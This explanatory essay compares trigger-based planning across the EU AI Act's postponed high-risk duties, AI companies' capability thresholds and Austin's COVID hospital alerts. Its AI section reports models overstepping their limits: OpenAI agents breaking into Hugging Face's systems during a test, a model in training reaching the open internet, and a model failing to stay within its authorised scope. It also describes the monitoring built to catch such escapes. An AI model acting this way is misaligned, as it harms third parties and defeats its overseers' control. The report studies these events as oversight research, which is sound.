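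The Act's high-risk requirements describe results. A provider must make its ranking program accurate, for example, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. Technology lawyer Andreas Splittgerber said in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) that technical standards were meant to give organisations "a very clear list of how to comply". If a provider follows an official European ("harmonised") standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement.

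Several steps therefore had to come before the start date. Standards bodies had to write the standards, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to issue guidance. Member states had to appoint supervisory authorities and approve the organisations that check some systems before sale. The invented certification plan followed much the same order.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 targets, according to AI CERTs, a vendor of AI certificates. The Commission also missed a February 2026 date for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and member states were late in appointing authorities. But lawmakers had fixed the start date for the high-risk duties without making it depend on these steps. The duties would have started on 2 August 2026 even without standards, and each provider would have had to work out for itself what compliance meant.

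### A start that depends on a decision

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law, would change when the high-risk duties start. Duties for stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, which could include harmonised standards, other technical specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. Duties for AI in products would start twelve months after that decision. If no decision came in time, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

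If $D$ is the date of the decision, the duties for stand-alone systems would start on

$$\min(D + 6 \text{ months},\ 2 \text{ December } 2027).$$

A decision on 1 December 2026 would have started the rules on 1 June 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have changed nothing, because the rules would have started on their fixed latest date anyway. For products, the corresponding cutoff was 2 August 2027.

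In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules" and that the support had to be in place first. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* provides some evidence for her concern. The Act's transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, mostly kept their date of 2 August 2026, yet the Commission's guidelines on them were still a draft in July. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* had favoured delaying those duties until the guidelines were ready too.

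The Commission did not compare its condition with a later fixed date, an obvious alternative that Parliament and the Council chose within months. It wrote that the amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested" in an impact assessment. In a pathways plan, the Commission would have had to compare the two options before choosing one.

### Why lawmakers chose dates

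Lawyers criticised the uncertain start date as soon as the proposal appeared. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that a package meant to simplify the rules could make them more complex. In *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), the law firm William Fry saw the benefit of not enforcing duties before standards existed, but pointed out that nobody knew when the Commission would decide. It advised clients to keep preparing under the old rules, since the proposal might not pass.

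The Commission could start the duties well before the latest dates, which is why CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* said businesses faced a "moving target". But it could hardly have started them before the original dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, so even a decision that day would have started the duties for stand-alone systems in January 2027, almost six months after the original deadline.

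Parliament published its proposed changes in February 2026 (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted a position with fixed dates on 13 March (AI CERTs). Negotiators failed to agree on 29 April and reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks (AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*). A spokesperson for Parliament told Pinsent Masons that both institutions had chosen fixed dates in the hope of more clarity and predictability.

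The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the Commission's two latest possible start dates but drops the decision that could have started the duties earlier. The table compares four ways of starting the duties for stand-alone systems. Nobody proposed the second, which is included to show the purpose of the latest possible date.

| Way of starting the duties | If the Commission finds the support adequate on 1 December 2026 | If the support is still inadequate in December 2027 |
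|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Condition with no latest date | 1 June 2027 | no start |
| Commission's proposal | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

One argument for fixed dates is that a condition can delay the duties indefinitely. This is a good argument against the second row but not against the Commission's proposal, under which the duties could never have started later than they will under the final law. Lawmakers gained a single date that companies can budget for, but gave up any chance of an earlier start.

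The loss from using fixed dates instead of conditions was probably small. On 20 October 2026 Andres Ojaver, a data protection consultant, said that work on the harmonised standards was still slow and that member states were still setting up their authorities (Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026)). At that point, the Commission would have had about seven months left to make a decision that could affect the outcome.

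A fixed date also gives a provider a reason to want the standards finished, because it must comply even if they are late. Under a condition, it would benefit from the delay. A fixed date loses this effect if the provider expects lawmakers to move it again, and the 2026 postponement made that expectation more reasonable. The date had lost much of its value for planning even before the change, because from November 2025 until six days before the deadline, companies had one date in law and another in a proposal.

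### Who would have declared the condition met

In pathways terms, the Commission's signpost was the availability of support for companies, and its trigger was that support becoming "adequate", a term the proposal did not define. London's plan had no trigger values either, but its officials were judging measurements of tides and walls, whereas the Commission would have been judging the work of standards bodies and its own guidelines, which were already late.

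Kennedys notes that the duties would have depended on the Commission's decision, not just on whether standards were available. The Commission could therefore have waited even after every standard was available, or started the duties with only guidelines in place. The proposal set no deadline for the decision. Its list of possible support measures also left out working national authorities, although their absence was one of the reasons for the delay, so in principle the Commission could have started the duties in a country where nobody was ready to enforce them.

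A more testable condition would have started the six months automatically once a standard had been published for each of the seven main requirements and every member state had appointed an authority. Anyone could have checked whether it had been met. But the slowest government could then have delayed the rules for the whole Union, so such a condition would still need a latest date.

### Who gains from a late start

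Any delay to the duties saves companies that sell high-risk systems the cost of complying in the meantime. The Act also gives them a lasting benefit from delay. Under its transitional rule, which the amendment kept, a system on the market before the start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before that date extends the exemption to all later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the exemption has no end date for systems sold to private buyers.

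In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system that goes on sale before 2 December 2027, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to rush systems to market before the rules start, especially the riskier ones, which carry the most duties.

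Delaying the high-risk rules creates lock-in, because each month of delay adds systems that the rules may never cover. By contrast, when the Thames planners moved a date, the walls went up earlier or later but still protected the same land. How long the AI systems stay exempt depends on how often providers redesign them. Many AI products change frequently, so the exemption may be shorter than Caroli fears, but a provider could also avoid improving an old design to keep the exemption.

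Companies also have an incentive to rush under a fixed date, and they know exactly how long they have. Under a condition, a provider would have had at least six months' warning, perhaps much more, and a reason to lobby for a later decision. Soares cites a count by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Both campaign groups oppose the delay, and the number of meetings doesn't show how much influence they had. Still, those with the most access can more easily influence a decision that has no deadline and no definition of "adequate". The latest date limited how much a company could gain from such lobbying.

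### Readiness and danger

In the invented town, faster sea-level rise brings the dike work forward. The Commission's condition instead depended on whether companies had the support they needed, not on how much harm the systems were doing. If faulty programs had suddenly led employers to reject thousands of qualified applicants, the rules would not have started any sooner. They might even have started later if standards bodies had needed more time to cover new kinds of system.

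A condition of this sort delays a duty that lawmakers have already decided is necessary, whereas a trigger in the pathways sense starts a duty that was not yet necessary when the trigger was set. AI companies' capability thresholds are closer to triggers, since they depend on what a model can do. If the town's officials set a cautious trigger, they may build too early, at some expense, but if the Commission sets a cautious standard of readiness, people go without protection for longer. The latest date for the duty to begin therefore matters more in the Commission's case.

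Danger should determine when a duty under AI rules starts. Planners need to begin enabling actions, such as writing standards and appointing authorities, early enough to finish them by the time the trigger arrives. In the AI Act, lawmakers fixed a date for the duty but left too little time for the enabling actions and too little pressure to complete them.

The amendment contains one response to growing harm. Parliament wanted a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and the final law includes it and also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans start on 2 December 2026. The recitals, which give the reasons for the law, refer to the widespread use of such systems since 2024. Lawmakers had not set a trigger for such a ban in advance. They were already negotiating an amending law, and without it the ban would probably have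 taken longer.

### The next date at risk

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start only once the support for meeting them was in place. The European Union's new law instead makes providing that support a task for the Commission. Under its recitals, the Commission should have the support in place "in due time" before the duties start, but they set no date for the standards. If providers of stand-alone systems need six months after the support is complete, as the Commission's proposal suggests, it has to be complete by 2 June 2027.

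Some of the deadlines in the law do not fit that estimate. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, only three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. The timing is better for AI in products, because the guidelines on combining the Act with existing product safety law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for those systems begin.

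European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, still gave 2028 as the year of full effect on 21 October 2026, and no further postponement had appeared by then. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either start the duties without them or move the date a second time. In pathways terms, 2 June 2027 is a useful warning date, but it comes too late for a second postponement if that takes as long as the first, which took eight months from proposal to law. A proposal would have to appear by about April 2027, when the standards bodies could still claim to be on time.

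## AI companies' capability thresholds: triggers that have been reached

The European Commission proposed a condition based on readiness, while the companies that build frontier models have set themselves conditions based on what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company should have once a model has them. In 2026 an OpenAI model reached the top level of the company's framework for the first time. Earlier that year Anthropic had rewritten its framework, before its models reached levels whose requirements it did not expect to meet alone.

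### A threshold, a test and a prepared response

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on policies that would tie AI development to safeguards. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains their general form. If a model has capability X, its developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them.

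A developer cannot test for this ability directly, because that would mean having novices make and release a weapon. Karnofsky describes substitutes ranging from laboratory trials with a harmless pathogen to simple questions about biology and chemistry. The simple questions were the most common tests in 2024. A model that does badly on them is clearly below the threshold, but one that does well may be above it or still well below it.

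In pathways terms, the threshold is the tipping point of the current safeguards, the tests are the signpost, and stronger safeguards are the next measure. Karnofsky suggests leaving a "buffer" by acting when tests show that a model is near the threshold, much as the invented town acts at 30 centimetres because its dike fails at 50. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 after finding that it could not predict that precisely how close a model was to a threshold. Its tests in one field had also not been designed to establish the margin.

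An if-then commitment also has the advantage that the Dutch researchers found when they tested flood defences against metres of sea-level rise instead of years. People who expect a dangerous ability next year and people who expect it in thirty years can agree on what a company should do when it arrives.

### The rules at three companies

The table gives the main rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current frameworks, and in the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's, which Karnofsky described.

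| Company and version | Thresholds | Response | If the safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in several fields | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | The release waits |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; the ability to sabotage from a trusted position; automated research | Keep at least the present protections; publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports | The company must delay only in certain competitive situations |
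| Google DeepMind, 2024 | "Critical capability levels" | Safeguards chosen case by case | The company pauses release or development, or adds other protections |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. When the company announced the 2025 version, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

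California, New York and the EU now require developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI (2026) has written a separate document explaining how its practices meet the California and EU rules. But in February 2026 Karnofsky saw no law close to requiring a pause. The companies therefore choose their own triggers, run most of the tests and can amend their frameworks.

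### OpenAI's cyber levels

Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December 2025 the company was already planning as though each new model could reach the High capability threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. With each later release it added safeguards against misuse, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and running classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

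On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The next day OpenAI published its conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

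OpenAI thus acted on doubt, 25 days before it had proof. Astra scored 100% on a set of tests built from known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so engineers built a second set from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that it could turn unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, the company began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

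The safeguards against customers misusing the model were largely ready because OpenAI had been improving them since February. In its tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. The company relies on classifiers and account checks to stop the attempts that get past Astra. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, a middle option between full release and no release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work.

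The 2025 framework requires safeguards for development only at Critical, and OpenAI was still building them on 7 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses in which models worked with tools. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. As in the example of the town's dike, the decision point had passed before the next measure was ready. The town can't stop the sea from rising, but OpenAI could pause its own development while it built the safeguards.

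Stopping is a workable fallback when the missing safeguards take weeks to build. OpenAI built its safeguards in weeks, partly because it had the staff and money, although it estimated that monitoring alone needed about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If they had taken two years, OpenAI would have faced the choice that Anthropic had tried to avoid in February.

### Anthropic's pause and its lead over rivals

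Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment always had an exception, in a footnote, although many people took it as a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

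The 2023 rules led to one clear success. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it introduced its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had led the rewriting of the policy, credits the framework with getting many departments to work on the same goal and doubts that Anthropic would have made its models so hard to trick without it.

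In the same case, the signpost proved ambiguous. Nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not claim they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but Anthropic (2026) reported that stronger models are available by the time such studies end. It called preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

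Anthropic expected much harder requirements at the next levels. Karnofsky thought the company would have to protect its model weights from government-backed attackers. He saw no way to do so in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the abilities that would trigger the requirements. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but having to pause at a threshold gives a company a strong reason to conclude that its models have not reached it.

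On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later a new version of the policy took effect without that threshold. Its only threshold for automated research was roughly the next level up in the old version, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Opus 4.6 probably did not cause the rewrite, since Karnofsky had been pushing for one for about a year, but the rewrite removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to show its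 models had not reached.

The new version also dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The security standard against theft by governments, for example, became a recommendation.

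Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps a commitment to delay in two situations, both limited to a "highly capable" model. The last two rows of the table are inferred from the policy's text, which has no rule for them.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
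| Strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have one can contain the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A competitor close behind has weak safeguards | No, though it may choose to |
| It cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are | No fixed rule; it uses its best judgement |

Anthropic has promised the least for the situation in the third row, which is the one that people worried about a race fear most. The policy also needs a signpost that Anthropic cannot observe directly, because the company has to estimate what its rivals will have and how well they will protect it. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

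Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation probably explains a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Dramatic means twice the normal rate, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. For example, if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company wants to detect self-reinforcing growth, and admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize".

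Williams and Freund, who work at a research institute on AI governance, at first disliked the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the public and to governments, whereas far fewer people will be alarmed if the company publishes a report admitting high risk but justifying a release. They later viewed the change more positively, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because the company now publishes regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only its staff use. They noted that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, since the policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits important information.

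Karnofsky responds to the point about warnings by saying that a pause on ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf. He may be right about his example of biological weapons risk. His argument is less clearly right for cyber abilities, where OpenAI's experts could show within weeks that Astra broke into protected systems. A company with such evidence could pause and explain why in a paragraph.

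### What set off the pauses of 2026

In February Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Within six months OpenAI had paused several kinds of work. The table sorts OpenAI's main pauses and one delay at Anthropic by cause. In the table, an incident is a case where a model did something harmful or unauthorised outside its test environment. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

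| Pause or delay | What set it off | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI's research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test | Incident |
| Summer: reinforcement learning (training by reward) on OpenAI's latest models for release, for two weeks | The same event; OpenAI also cited Astra's abilities | Incident, with capability as a second reason |
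| From 7 August: work on Astra without the stricter security controls | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Preset capability trigger |
| Until 28 August: OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI wanted better security and more evidence of alignment first | Mixed |
| September: training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the open internet, after earlier incidents | Incident |
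| Autumn: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Alignment test |
| Anthropic: six-week delay in the first stage of training new frontier models | Anthropic said the decision was independent of any incident | Unclear |

The details of the September pause and Anthropic's delay come from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains why OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited Astra as a model the company was holding back to meet its safety standards.

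Only one of the seven pauses came purely from a preset capability trigger. Karnofsky's prediction holds in a narrow sense, since that pause lasted weeks and affected one model. But companies paused more often because of their models' actual behaviour than because of their capabilities, a pattern that neither Karnofsky nor his critics emphasised.

The July incident happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its top threshold and the only level at which its framework required safeguards during development. Judging by OpenAI's later tests, the safeguards it used for released models would probably have prevented the break-in, but they were not running when it happened. In planning terms, the tipping point came before the trigger, because the existing measure had already failed to prevent serious harm. The thresholds rate ability, and an agent prone to leaving its test environment can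 do damage with less ability than a Critical model has.

After the incident, OpenAI created a faster trigger. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it immediately alerts staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule resembles a trigger on a pathways map more closely than any capability level does, because it has a signpost that staff can watch continuously, a fixed time limit and a default response.

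The rule has passed some early tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged September's breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring in place, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence, because engineers had built the system after studying that incident. September's model still reached the internet, so the monitoring shortened the breach but did not prevent it.

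Astra did well in OpenAI's alignment tests before its release. In a simulated version of the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to access surrounding systems in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. A later version of Astra did not stay within its limits reliably enough to be released. A good result for one version therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, so the company has to test each one. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers.

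### Triggers without a shared response

OpenAI's agents were working in one company's test but caused damage at another. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that company frameworks are poorly suited to such cases. He grants that they contain clear internal triggers, but each framework covers only one company's models, treats one type of danger at a time, and concentrates on prevention. If prevention fails, the companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments involved have no agreed response and may have to discuss one for the first time during the crisis.

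In experiments where players must together pay enough to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when they do not know exactly where the threshold lies. Even players who would prefer to cooperate hold back, because each expects the others to do so. If these games are a fair model of rival AI companies, the ambiguity that Anthropic found in its biological tests would have the same effect on them.

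Mengesha proposes a public "Scenario Response Registry". An authority would publish a list of possible emergencies, and each organisation would file the conditions under which it would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might also deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act when their declared trigger was reached.

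The deposit is the most useful part of the proposal, because it would make ignoring a trigger expensive. It would work only if companies could not quietly redefine the trigger first, so the registry would need a rule on amendments. Nobody has tried such a registry, and Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers, which reduce their flexibility. His paper also describes the frameworks as containing firm commitments to halt, which is no longer true of Anthropic's.

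On 1 December 2026 InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wanted common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under this shared trigger, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level. OpenAI described its own pause as costly and said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

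The main signpost would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Like crop area in the Dutch plan, it is indirect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits. Governments have had to consider how rivals behave when a trigger puts them at a disadvantage in other areas, such as export controls and arms agreements.

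### Did the triggers work?

The Astra case supports the view that these triggers changed what companies did. A test result led OpenAI to stop some of its most valuable work within a day, before any regulator asked it to. The company then strengthened its safeguards and released the model in a restricted form. ASL-3 had a similar effect at Anthropic a year earlier, and Anthropic judged the burden reasonable.

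The opposite view is that companies rewrite their triggers when a model reaches them. Anthropic removed a threshold two weeks after reporting that the threshold was getting hard to rule out, and it has changed a threshold's definition in three of the four revisions since. Eleven days after OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model had reached its Critical threshold, it announced that it would revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to models approaching the framework's limits.

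OpenAI's and Anthropic's rewrites went in different directions. OpenAI has added monitoring, evidence of alignment during training and a review at each stage, but it announced these practices in a blog post and can withdraw them as easily as it adopted them. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added public reports, but withdrew its promise to stop at higher levels. Revising a plan is normal in pathways planning, but when the Environment Agency revised the Thames plan in 2023, it brought deadlines forward and kept the standard of protection. Anthropic changed its standard from a commitment about its own actions to a recommendation for everyone.

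Much of the difference between the triggers that held and those that did not comes from how hard the required measures were to put in place. The measures for ASL-3 and for Astra existed or were a few weeks of engineering away. For the higher levels, Anthropic had left the required safeguards largely undefined in 2023, hoping to fill them in later. When it tried, it found that RAND, a research organisation, considered the strongest level of protection against theft "currently not possible". A pathways map drawn with the same information would have shown a line ending in a bar with no transfer station before it. A planner would have had to look for another measure or accept a stop years before the trigger came close.

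The old policy did include a stop, and the company's decision to withdraw it is hard to separate from its interests, even if its argument about rivals is correct. The same organisation trains the model, runs the tests, judges the safeguards, amends the rules and pays the people who do the checking. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies. Anthropic itself writes that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

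Judging by the evidence from 2026, company triggers can bring forward safeguards that a company is able to build and willing to pay for. They have not yet been shown to hold a model back for long while a rival releases one of similar ability. GPT-6.1 Astra may become the first such case, and the alignment test that stopped it was not part of the 2025 thresholds.

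## Setting triggers on fast growth: Austin's hospital alerts and AI task length

A trigger at a lower level of ability would have given OpenAI's engineers more time to build safeguards for Astra. Planners can calculate how much lower a trigger has to be if they know the lead time and how the signpost grows.

### The timing rule

For a signpost that rises steadily, the rule is the one the invented town used for its dike. With a tipping point at the value $X$, a lead time of $L$ and a rise of $r$ a year, planners have to act at

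$$\text{trigger} = X - rL.$$

If a dike stops meeting its standard at 1 metre of sea-level rise and takes 30 years to replace, and the sea rises 10 millimetres a year, planners have to start replacing it when the sea has risen 0.7 metres.

Some signposts double at regular intervals instead. If the doubling time is $d$, the signpost goes through $L/d$ doublings during the lead time, and planners have to act at

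$$\text{trigger} = \frac{X}{2^{L/d}}.$$

Suppose a city has 200 intensive care beds, the number of patients doubles every week, and restrictions take three weeks to stop the rise. Three doublings multiply the number of patients by eight, so the city has to impose restrictions at 25 patients, and its mayor has to defend them to the public while seven out of eight beds are still free.

A mistake about the growth rate also does more damage when the signpost keeps doubling than when it rises steadily. If the sea rises twice as fast as the planners assumed, it stands at 1.3 metres when the new dike is ready, 30% above the limit. If the number of patients doubles twice as often as assumed, it doubles six times in three weeks, and the city has 1,600 patients for 200 beds.

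A mistake about the tipping point does less damage when growth is fast. If the city turns out to have only 100 beds, it should have acted one week earlier. By contrast, if the dike fails at 0.9 metres instead of 1 metre, the planners should have started ten years earlier. So where growth is fast, estimating the doubling time and the lead time deserves more effort than finding the exact limit.

### Hospital admissions in Austin

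In spring 2020, the Austin area of Texas, with about 2.2 million people, faced this problem with COVID-19. A simulation in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand* projected that delaying restrictions by two weeks would bring the peak in demand for care forward by four weeks and leave too few intensive care beds. The city ordered residents to stay at home on 24 March. According to *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, each infected person was infecting about 0.9 others by early April. Texas began to reopen on 1 May, and by 6 June the figure had risen to 1.7.

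The mayor and the county judge, who heads the county government, had asked researchers when the city should shut down again. An epidemic slows as people become immune and speeds up when they meet more often, so the researchers could not simply use a fixed doubling time. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) instead simulated 300 possible epidemics and searched by computer for the triggers that required the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the chance of running out of hospital beds at 1% or less.

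Austin's alerts used daily hospital admissions, averaged over seven days, as the signpost because confirmed cases depended on how many people could get a test and deaths came too late. If an epidemic doubles every week, a signpost that lags by three weeks shows it at an eighth of its current size. The seven-day average evens out weekend gaps in reporting but adds a delay of about three days.

The search produced two trigger values. The city would lock down when admissions passed 80 a day before the end of September 2020, or 215 a day after that. The later value is higher, presumably because many people would have been infected by then and a further wave would die down without a lockdown. The city would lift a lockdown once admissions fell below the trigger and patients filled less than 60% of the beds available for COVID-19.

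| Policy from May 2020 | Days of lockdown up to September 2021 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent lockdown | 555 | 81 |
| No further lockdown | 38 | 2,957, without counting extra deaths from the lack of beds |
| Lockdown at 80, later 215, admissions a day | 135 | 2,929 |
| Lockdown at 30, later 110, with weaker protection of vulnerable people | 346 | 6,527 |

The triggers protected hospitals, but Duque and colleagues noted that they were not designed to minimise deaths. An overly cautious trigger of 50 admissions a day would also have kept the hospitals within capacity, but with more than 150 extra days of lockdown.

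The simulation left out the delay between an order and people changing their behaviour, which is part of the lead time. Duque and colleagues suggested adding a buffer, or using several stages so that each change would be smaller. The city adopted a five-stage chart. Duque and colleagues had expected admissions to trigger a lockdown in mid-June. Austin limited gatherings and required masks on 15 June, and Texas closed bars on 26 June and imposed its own mask order on 3 July. The epidemic then slowed rapidly, so the intermediate measures seem to have been enough that summer.

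### Which trigger protects the beds

Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, extended the model to four stages: blue (voluntary precautions), yellow, orange and red (a stay-at-home order). They assumed that a day in each stage cost society ten times as much as a day in the stage below. Because intensive care beds would run out before ordinary beds, they looked for triggers that kept intensive care patients within the 331-bed capacity in at least 95% of simulations. The resulting triggers were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red.

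They then ran other rules through the same simulated year, starting in October 2020:

| Rule | Red stage starts at | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, set to protect intensive care | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, set to protect intensive care | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, set to protect all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
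| France's rule | COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard's rule | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

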